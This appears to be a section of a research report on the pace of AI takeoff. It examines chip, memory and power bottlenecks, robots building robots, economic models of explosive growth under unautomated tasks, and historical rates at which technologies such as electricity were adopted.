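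Growth can still be fast despite a two-year delay, because companies can build many factories at once, but they have to start very early. For new factories alone to double capacity every nine months, the capacity under construction at any time would have to be more than five times the capacity already running. TSMC is planning six chip factories in Arizona and announced several more in July 2026. That is a large expansion by the industry's standards, but far less than five times the company's existing capacity in Taiwan.

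### The memory shortage

Memory is the clearest current example of one slow component holding back the rest. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Epoch AI found that memory became the bottleneck in 2025, just as the shortage of advanced packaging was easing. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centres would take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. At that share, diverting all the remaining memory from phones, cars and other products would increase data centres' supply by less than half. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start up.

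In October 2026, SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Customers have already reserved more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its 2026 budget for expanding production is at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion), about a third more than in 2025. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, so a lack of cash probably isn't limiting its construction. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, points to increasingly complex manufacturing. Samsung and SK Hynix's huge new Korean sites will need a decade of continuous work before they are fully running, according to Saleem (2026) in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*.

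Memory makers also have reason to fear building too much. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' worries that record spending could end in oversupply. Between the middle of the year and late October, SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value. Companies that expect a glut build cautiously, but human-level AI would give them much more reason to expect a huge rise in demand. Today's building plans therefore probably understate how fast memory makers could expand.

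### Power and data centres

One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts. By late 2025, AI data centres had a combined power capacity of tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to peak demand in the state of New York. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. At that rate, if computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, its power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. Starting from 30 gigawatts, five doublings would bring demand to 960 gigawatts in about six years, roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

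The data centres themselves are quick to build. In 2024, xAI fitted out the first stage of its Colossus 1 data centre inside an existing factory building in about four months. Since then, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. One former record holder, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate.

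Power plants and grid connections take longer. A typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier. By 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade. Data centre developers avoid some of the wait by installing gas engines, batteries or solar panels on site. Much of the remaining wait is paperwork, which builders could in principle shorten without new technology.

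### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up this construction as well as improve its own software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two physical feedback loops besides the software one. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Existing factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories.

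| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new AI | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months, to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years, to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold, with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought's estimate of the chance of acceleration rises to 75% when the first two loops work together and 90% with all three. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They suggest a takeoff could still happen if the software loop died out, though it would begin more slowly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace because building takes time, then accelerates until capacity doubles in months or less.

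The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, is the most likely to sustain itself, because copying machines doesn't get harder the way finding ideas does. Each doubling of chip research effort has so far produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, but easy improvements can run out. Twice as many robots, by contrast, can build twice as many robots, as long as they can get the materials. If they also improve robot design even slightly, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

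### From human hands to robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in which AI and machines build more machines, power plants and factories, which then help build even more. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots without people, and finally much smaller machines assemble products atom by atom.

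The first phase needs no new hardware beyond a phone or a headset. An AI could talk an inexperienced worker through wiring a substation, and one monitoring every building site could keep materials from arriving late. This could raise output considerably, but the gain levels off because the number of workers stays about the same.

In the second phase, the workforce itself can grow. Let c be the number of years one robot has to work to produce another, including its share of the work in all the mines, factories and power plants behind it. Each robot then produces 1/c robots a year. If robots last L years on average, 1/L of them wear out each year. When all of them work on expansion, their number grows at the rate

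g = 1/c − 1/L

and doubles every ln 2 / g years. Even robots that never wore out would need 0.69 × c years to double, so that is the shortest possible time for a given build cost.

| Work needed to build one robot | Doubling time if robots last 5 years | Doubling time if robots last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 year | 10 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
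| 4 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 5 years | never | 6.9 years |

Durability hardly matters unless robots are expensive to build. In an interview with Forethought, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, discussed why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A machine that lasts thirty years is of little use to an economy that will have replaced all its designs by then.

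Two further adjustments lengthen the doubling time. If half the robots make houses and food instead of more robots, the work needed per new robot (c) in effect doubles. And if a new robot enters service a year after its builders do the work, the doubling time rises from 10 months to 19 for robots that take one robot-year of work to build and last five years.

The hard part is estimating c. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks by working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker. The number of robots would take longer to double than the month or so this implies, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the equipment it needs to be productive, and its labour would soon be worth much less than $30 an hour if there were millions like it.

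Binder therefore uses American input-output tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has. Together they show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminium, and how much aluminium it takes to make the machinery. Binder then calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could expand together if machines did all the work. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, output would double every 20 months.

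Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are little use without workers to staff them. People also consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, and most improvements in production methods would raise the growth rate. But the calculation also assumes an economy that already has the right mix of robots, machine tools and power plants. An economy that had just acquired human-level AI would have very few robots and too few of the tools to make them.

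For that transition, Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If each later doubling took one to two years, five doublings of electricity would take nine to twelve years. Growth would pass 30% a year, which marks the end of takeoff, once the doubling time fell below about 2.6 years. Electricity generation would reach that rate after roughly four years, but total output might grow at a different rate.

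The third phase is much more speculative. If a machine shrinks to a tenth of its length and its parts move at the same speed, each movement takes a tenth of the time, so the machine can assemble its own weight in parts about ten times as fast. Some bacteria can copy themselves in 20 minutes, which suggests how far this could go. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. At that rate, a 100,000-fold expansion would take about four months, and shortages of energy and materials would soon stop the growth. But bacteria need ready-made nutrients, and nobody knows how to build a tiny machine that can copy itself and also make useful products.

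### How fast industry has grown before

History offers a check on Binder's rates, since people have sometimes expanded production very quickly.

| What grew | Time per doubling | Time for five doublings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| American military aircraft built per year, 1940–1944 | 1 year | 5 years |
| Solar power capacity worldwide, 2010–2024 | 2.5 years | 13 years |
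| Chinese steel production, 2000–2010 | 4.3 years | 22 years |
| Chinese electricity generation, 2000–2010 | 6 years | 31 years |

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, and output by weight grew even faster because the later aircraft were larger. Many of the workers had never built an aircraft, but managers divided the work into simple steps that people could learn in weeks. This suggests that AI could also expand production quickly by directing human workers.

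But the aircraft industry grew by taking people, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. Total American industrial output only a little more than doubled between 1939 and 1943, even though the country began with idle factories and millions of unemployed. Like those aircraft, AI chips are a small, well-funded product that can draw on existing industries, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast those industries could all grow at once.

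Solar panels may be a better model for an automated economy than steelworks or large power stations. Factories make millions of identical panels, and crews can install them almost anywhere without waiting for one large project to finish. Robots, batteries and small modular factories could be built the same way. Steelworks and large power stations are harder to expand like this, and each doubling of either took China four to six years, even with plentiful labour and strong government support.

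All these build-ups depended on human workers, so they don't set an upper limit on how fast robots could build. They are probably a good guide to the first few years after human-level AI, when robots are scarce and people still do most of the physical work. A first doubling of heavy industry in about four years would match the American wartime record. Later doublings in one or two years would be unprecedented at that scale. The reason to expect them is that factories could manufacture their own workforce, which is also unprecedented.

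### Robots in late 2026

Robots are improving quickly, but their number is still growing more slowly than the number of AI chips. Companies installed about 540,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, roughly twice as many as ten years earlier. Most of them repeat a fixed set of movements. Robots that could build factories would have to cope with unfamiliar objects and unexpected problems.

AI is starting to supply that flexibility. According to Binder, language models now operate robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other models learn fine movements from recordings of people controlling machines remotely. Robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder takes this as evidence that progress in general AI carries over to robots.

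Robots would also need to be very reliable to build a factory. A robot that got each step right 96% of the time would complete a twenty-step job correctly only 44% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

Binder argues that robot bodies have long been good enough for skilled work. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an equally skilled AI should be able to as well. Humanoid robots are also becoming affordable. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

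This argument is strong if AI matches people at all intellectual work, including controlling machines in real time. It is weaker if the AI can program and write as well as people but still struggles to judge where its robotic hand is. Takeoff could then begin with office work, and robots could follow years later. Cheap remote-controlled arms also aren't the same as tough, dexterous machines that can work for years in mines and on building sites.

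### Materials, practical skill and slow experiments

Binder disputes some sceptics' view that raw materials would stop an industrial explosion. He argues that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a tenfold rise in its costs would add less than a tenth to total costs. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out after output had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would double in size closer to every two years than every year.

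Materials can still be slow to arrive even if they make up a small share of costs. Memory chips are also a small part of the world economy, yet a shortage of them is holding back AI. A new mine has typically taken well over a decade to go from discovery to production, though much of that time is spent on exploration, financing and permits. Existing mines can expand sooner, and engineers can often replace one metal with another. Material shortages therefore seem more likely to delay the start of an industrial explosion by years than to prevent one.

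The need for practical skill could also slow expansion. Experienced workers often know things that aren't in any manual, such as how a machine sounds before it fails. SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan. The company's first Arizona factory took nearly five years to build because of labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TSMC has since learned how to build there and is reportedly aiming to build later factories in about two years.

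Forethought expects this kind of knowledge to delay the automation of chip research, because specialists pass it from master to apprentice and AI companies have little data on it. TechInsights estimates that it takes 20 years to produce a factory or construction worker and 30 to produce a PhD, counting from conception. But AI would only have to learn each skill once, because a developer could copy the trained AI to every factory on the same day. The delay would come from giving the first AI enough experience, especially if chipmakers refused to share their methods.

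Delays from slow physical experiments are harder to avoid. According to TechInsights, making a chip takes about three months. If each test of a new process needs a finished chip, ten tests in a row take about two and a half years, however clever the researchers are. Tests of battery ageing and metal fatigue can take longer still. AI could run many tests at once, simulate some of them and choose the rest more carefully, but it couldn't skip a test whose result determines the next one.

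Binder's calculation uses production methods that already existed in 2017, so robots can multiply without waiting for such experiments. Machines that assemble products atom by atom first need a long series of discoveries. Slow experiments are therefore a bigger obstacle to doubling times of weeks than to doubling times of a year or two.

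## Whether unautomated tasks hold back economic growth

Even if the number of robots could double every year or two, total output would grow that fast only if AI also sped up the production of whatever else people pay for. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

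### The argument for explosive growth

"Explosive growth" usually means that world output grows by at least 30% a year, the pace that also marks the end of takeoff. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against it.

The case in favour starts with production's need for both labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). Firms can turn some of their output into more capital, but they can't manufacture workers. If labour has a 70% weight in production, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, doubling capital with the same workforce raises output by only about 23%.

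If AI can replace workers, firms can add labour by buying chips, electricity and robots. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and the richer economy can pay for still more AI workers. If technology stayed fixed, growth would be fast but steady. Growth accelerates if some of the AI workers do research, because every firm can use a new method at the same time, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles output.

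Erdil and Besiroglu think a similar loop explains why growth sped up over much of history. When technology limited how many people the land could feed, better technology led to more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer, and AI could restart it.

Growth can accelerate even if ideas are hard to find. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that people can produce, including AI workers, rise by 1%. Growth accelerates if d plus the returns to research, r, is more than 1. Bloom and colleagues put r at 0.32 for the American economy, so d would have to be above 0.68. Copying every factory and worker should double output, which would make d equal to 1, but d is lower to the extent that production depends on things nobody can make more of, such as land.

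Cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth even without new ideas. In a simpler model with fixed technology, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if:

cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and the cost covers enough chips and electricity to do an average American worker's job. If the job takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, an AI worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and saving 20% of output would be enough, which Western countries have often done. If it takes 10¹⁶, an AI worker cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the tenfold gap would close in just over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, so it fits office work better than construction.

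One objection is that AI workers don't buy consumer goods. When the human population doubles, it can buy twice as much of the same food and housing, but growth driven by AI requires each person to consume more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research. They reply that consumption could still grow a lot, because giving everyone the living standards of their country's richest residents would require many times today's output but no new technology.

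### What happens when some tasks still need people

A more serious objection is that AI may not replace labour everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) is the starting point for much of the later work on this. It treats AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another, at an assumed pace. It combines this with the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which some products become cheap and people spend a growing share of their income on things that are hard to improve, such as nursing or live music. Growth in the whole economy then slows towards the pace of those sectors.

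In this framework, an economy can automate nearly every task and still grow slowly, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research. If some tasks remain unautomated, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, just as the outcome of the software loop depended on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks, each starting with one unit of work. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. AI then does unlimited amounts of nine tenths of the tasks, so their reciprocals fall to zero. If workers stay where they are, the other tasks still get one unit each, so the average reciprocal falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold. If all the workers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, each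 of those gets ten units, so the average reciprocal falls to 0.01 and output rises a hundredfold.

More generally, if a share f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)) when workers stay put and (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)) when they move. With a tenth of tasks left, this gives:

| σ | Rise in output if workers stay | Rise in output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
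| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 215-fold | 2,154-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

If nine tenths of tasks become a thousand times as productive and workers stay in their current tasks, output rises about 500-fold at an elasticity of one, and further improvements keep raising it without limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises 9.9-fold, just short of its 10-fold limit.

The ceiling on output also disappears, whatever the elasticity, once AI can do the last remaining task. Output stays finite because chips and robots still have to be built, but it can grow as fast as they multiply.

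Output can grow explosively before it reaches a ceiling. At 30% growth a year, output takes nearly nine years to rise tenfold and about seventeen and a half to rise a hundredfold. Spread evenly over thirty years, the same increases mean growth of only 8% and 17% a year.

Fast growth is also likely to come late, because automating a task raises output more when fewer tasks remain. Suppose σ is 0.5, workers move to the remaining tasks at once, and AI makes another 3% of the original tasks free each year. Annual output growth is 6% in the first year, first exceeds 30% in the 27th and reaches 69% in the 30th. If AI instead makes 30% of the original tasks free each year, output doubles in the first year.

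### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies models of the software loop, applies this reasoning to AI that could eventually do everything people can. He thinks growth may well accelerate but that "weak links" will delay the large gains. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its users aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

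The idea of weak links comes partly from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring became brittle in cold weather. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the case to explain why one poor component can limit a whole process. The blogger, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, expects AI to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

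Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, setting σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all of that work for free, output would rise by about 0.9%, or 2% if σ were 0.5. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at half of all paid work, roughly the part people could do remotely at a computer. This work accounts for a third of output, but automating it would raise output by only 19%, compared with 50% at σ = 0.5 and almost 240% at σ = 0.75.

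These calculations assume that the rest of the economy doesn't change, as in the example where workers stay put. If all the people and equipment that AI replaced could move to the other two thirds of the economy without loss, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula would give a gain of 78% instead of 19%. The calculations also leave out anything the AI might invent.

Jones and Tonetti include inventions in a separate simulation. In it, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. The result depends most on how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do.

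| | Machines improve as in the private sector as a whole | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly productivity growth minus people's | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not this century | income becomes infinite before 2060 |

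In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both cases eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

They regard the two cases as extremes. But even in the faster one, machines take over tasks gradually, with no sudden change when AI reaches human level. In their model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gains build up later as the machine improves. Human-level AI might be more like the example in which tasks suddenly become free, at least for intellectual work, because its developers could run millions of copies as soon as they had trained it.

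In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection to a version of the model in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

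The historical evidence for weak links is good, though the measurements behind the model are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". By its estimates, machines did 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. That share falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. Either way, it took a great deal of automation to keep growth at its usual rate.

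The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite a newer estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 but use 0.3, because they need the elasticity between tasks. That elasticity is lower because the one between capital and labour also reflects firms giving more tasks to machines when wages rise.

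Even with a σ of 0.3, a takeoff is possible if AI leaves only a tenth of tasks to people and workers can move into those tasks. Output would then rise 27-fold, enough for more than twelve years of 30% growth. But if robots lag and half of all tasks still need people, output rises only 2.7-fold. So the share of tasks left to people matters at least as much as the elasticity.

### Faster results from automated research

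Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get explosive growth much sooner. In their model, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, as in the chip technology loop, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

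Suppose a doubling of software efficiency leads directly to only 0.7 of another doubling, too little for the software loop to sustain itself. If it also leads to 0.4 of a doubling through better chips and larger research budgets, the total is 1.1, enough for progress to accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. For the reasons Ord gives, this result is better read as a sign of extremely rapid growth than as a prediction of when output becomes infinite.

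Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth in their computer-industry case if machines can eventually do every task, but it takes about forty years from their 2020 starting point. Much of the difference probably comes from the pace of automation. Davidson and colleagues simulate AI doing all software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research gradually, along with all other tasks.

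Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulator for comparing assumptions like these. Users choose the settings, so it doesn't give a single growth forecast. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. This produces effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for them. Their output pays for more investment, though building faster costs more.

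Users can change how well tasks substitute for one another, how fast firms can build, and how much effective compute full automation requires. They can also choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good. In the earlier example, that choice determined whether output rose a hundredfold or tenfold.

GATE's simplifications could bias its results in either direction. An imaginary planner who knows the future makes every investment decision, so the economy may invest in AI earlier and more heavily than real companies would, though an optional setting adds uncertainty about when AI will be able to do more tasks. The model also doesn't distinguish manual from intellectual work, so it can't represent a long delay between AI that does office work and robots that do manual work. But it also leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated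 to AI, which could make its estimate of total growth too low.

In such a model, the length of the transition depends largely on how much more compute full automation needs than the first economically important AI. Erdil and Besiroglu say the largest plausible gap anyone has suggested is about ten billionfold. They think growth in chips and better methods would close even that gap in 30 to 40 years at the very slowest. They are estimating what AI can do, and they assume that computing power and better methods are enough to automate the hardest tasks.

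Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections to explosive growth. They judge five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce inputs such as land, slow automation, unreliable AI and flawed statistics. They think the other four are very unlikely to prevent it: that research is harder than expected, that people prefer human service, that earlier technologies didn't speed up growth, and that physical limits will intervene.

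Their estimate of how much output could grow despite demand for human service depends heavily on σ. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. With their σ of 0.7, output could still rise between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold if workers moved to those tasks. With a σ of 0.3, the same formula gives only a 27-fold to 72-fold rise.

If AI can do most or all human work, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, and they call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. Five independent obstacles, each with a 13% chance of preventing explosive growth, would together have about a 50% chance of preventing it. But Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are correlated, because AI that is good at getting around one bottleneck would probably be good at getting around others. They stop short of confidently predicting explosive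 growth because economic models have never been tested on anything like an economy run by AI.

### What GDP can miss

Weak links are another reason gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, can fail to reflect changes in technology. In the example with σ = 0.5 and workers who stay put, suppose AI has already made nine tenths of tasks a hundred times as productive. A further hundredfold increase in their productivity would raise output by only 9%.

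Jones shows that computers are everywhere but still account for only a few percent of American output because their prices have fallen so far. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, points out that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if overall growth is slow.

The small rise in GDP could be accurate. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of consumers, GDP rises exactly in step with how well off people are, because people who already have plenty of the cheap things gain little from more of them. Even so, chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively while spending on human services held GDP growth down.

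Actual measurement errors are probably smaller. Statisticians can be slow to include new products, and free services such as Wikipedia have no price. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged about 2.5%.

The growth data show no sign of a takeoff so far. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet, and Jones finds no lasting departure from that trend. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case starts with growth of 4.2%, well above the economy's current rate.

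This is only weak evidence about what human-level AI would do. Software is one of the fields where AI has advanced furthest, but on Jones and Tonetti's figures, making all of today's software free would add at most about one ordinary year's growth. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, any lasting effect of current language models would probably take years to appear in output or productivity data, because businesses have to adapt first.

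Forecasts for the near term are also low. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would leave growth far below 30%. But these forecasts are for AI that still needs people for much of its work, so we can learn little from them about how the economy would grow once AI could replace those people.

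## How quickly firms and people put AI to use

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker. Real firms have often taken decades to adopt new technology, because reorganising work around it takes longer than buying it. If human-level AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, takeoff could last thirty years even if the AI improves itself within months.

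*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides adoption into two stages, in which individuals first learn to use a tool and organisations later change how they work.

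| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows this stage for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | principles of electromagnetism | large language models | researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | motors that factories could buy | code editors with AI built in | capable models may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | a motor replaces a steam engine | people make simple apps with AI | learning to use it, safety |
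| Reorganisation | factories designed around small motors | services designed around each customer | habits of organisations, laws and norms |

### Electricity and computers

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of slow adoption. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay that discusses David's work, only 3% of homes had electric light at the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the lightbulb. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, list the horsepower installed in American factories. Dividing the horsepower of electric motors by the total gives these shares:

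| 1899 | 1904 | 1909 | 1914 | 1919 | 1925 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 25% | 39% | 55% | 73% | 82% |

Devine (1983) puts the 1929 share slightly lower, at 78%, and notes that factories had first used electric motors 45 years earlier.

The economic gains came late. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

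Steam-powered factories ran their machines from long shafts and belts, and many owners at first just used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which removed the need for heavy overhead shafts. Factories could then spread out on one floor, with machines arranged in the order that materials moved through them. Few owners thought this layout was worth replacing a serviceable building.

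Slow reorganisation explains only part of the delay. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, which made labour-saving factories more attractive. Money to build them was also plentiful. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of these changes, so a forty-year delay isn't a fixed property of new technologies.

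*The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) used the history of electrification to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. The economist Robert Solow had joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors. Sceptics argued that the spread of computers had little in common with that of electricity, but David later published further evidence for the comparison.

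### Why adoption could take decades

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Benchmark records are therefore weak evidence against it. A better test is how much work people and firms hand over to AI.

People who expect slow adoption have responded to the AI progress of 2026 mainly by pointing to reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares two AI agents that are both 70% accurate. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so the firm has to check everything it does. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured whether agents performed consistently,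 coped with small changes in the setting, detected their mistakes, and failed in recoverable ways. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision and handling high-stakes tasks. A hospital or bank can use a general-purpose agent if somebody checks its work, but the checking limits how much time the agent saves.

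Software engineering is a useful test because adoption has been exceptionally fast and regulation does little to slow it. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that works for the customer. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast.

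Narayanan and Kapoor also examined companies that blamed layoffs on AI. The payments company Block, for example, announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 and said AI allowed it to work with smaller teams. Every company they examined was under financial pressure, which suggests that AI was at least partly a convenient explanation.

These are good reasons to expect current AI to spread slowly, but they apply less well to human-level AI, which could also work out what a customer needs and manage the delivery. Delays from outside the AI would remain. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

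In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected in November that people and organisations would set the pace. But they treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, the delay depends partly on how hard governments and firms try to shorten it.

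Their timetable also starts earlier than takeoff does. Narayanan thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. If that took twenty years from 2026, the transformation would be complete in 2046, and if human-level AI arrived in 2030, takeoff would last sixteen years.

### Why AI could spread faster

Some reply that a slow start is weak evidence about what follows. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it will, people will no longer be the bottleneck.

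Adopting AI also requires much less of users than adopting electricity did. A factory owner in 1905 had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas an accountant can start using a new AI model on an old laptop. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that firms mostly adopt AI through subscriptions. The typical firm has added little equipment, unlike in earlier waves of technology. The equipment sits in the developers' data centres, where one upgrade can reach every customer.

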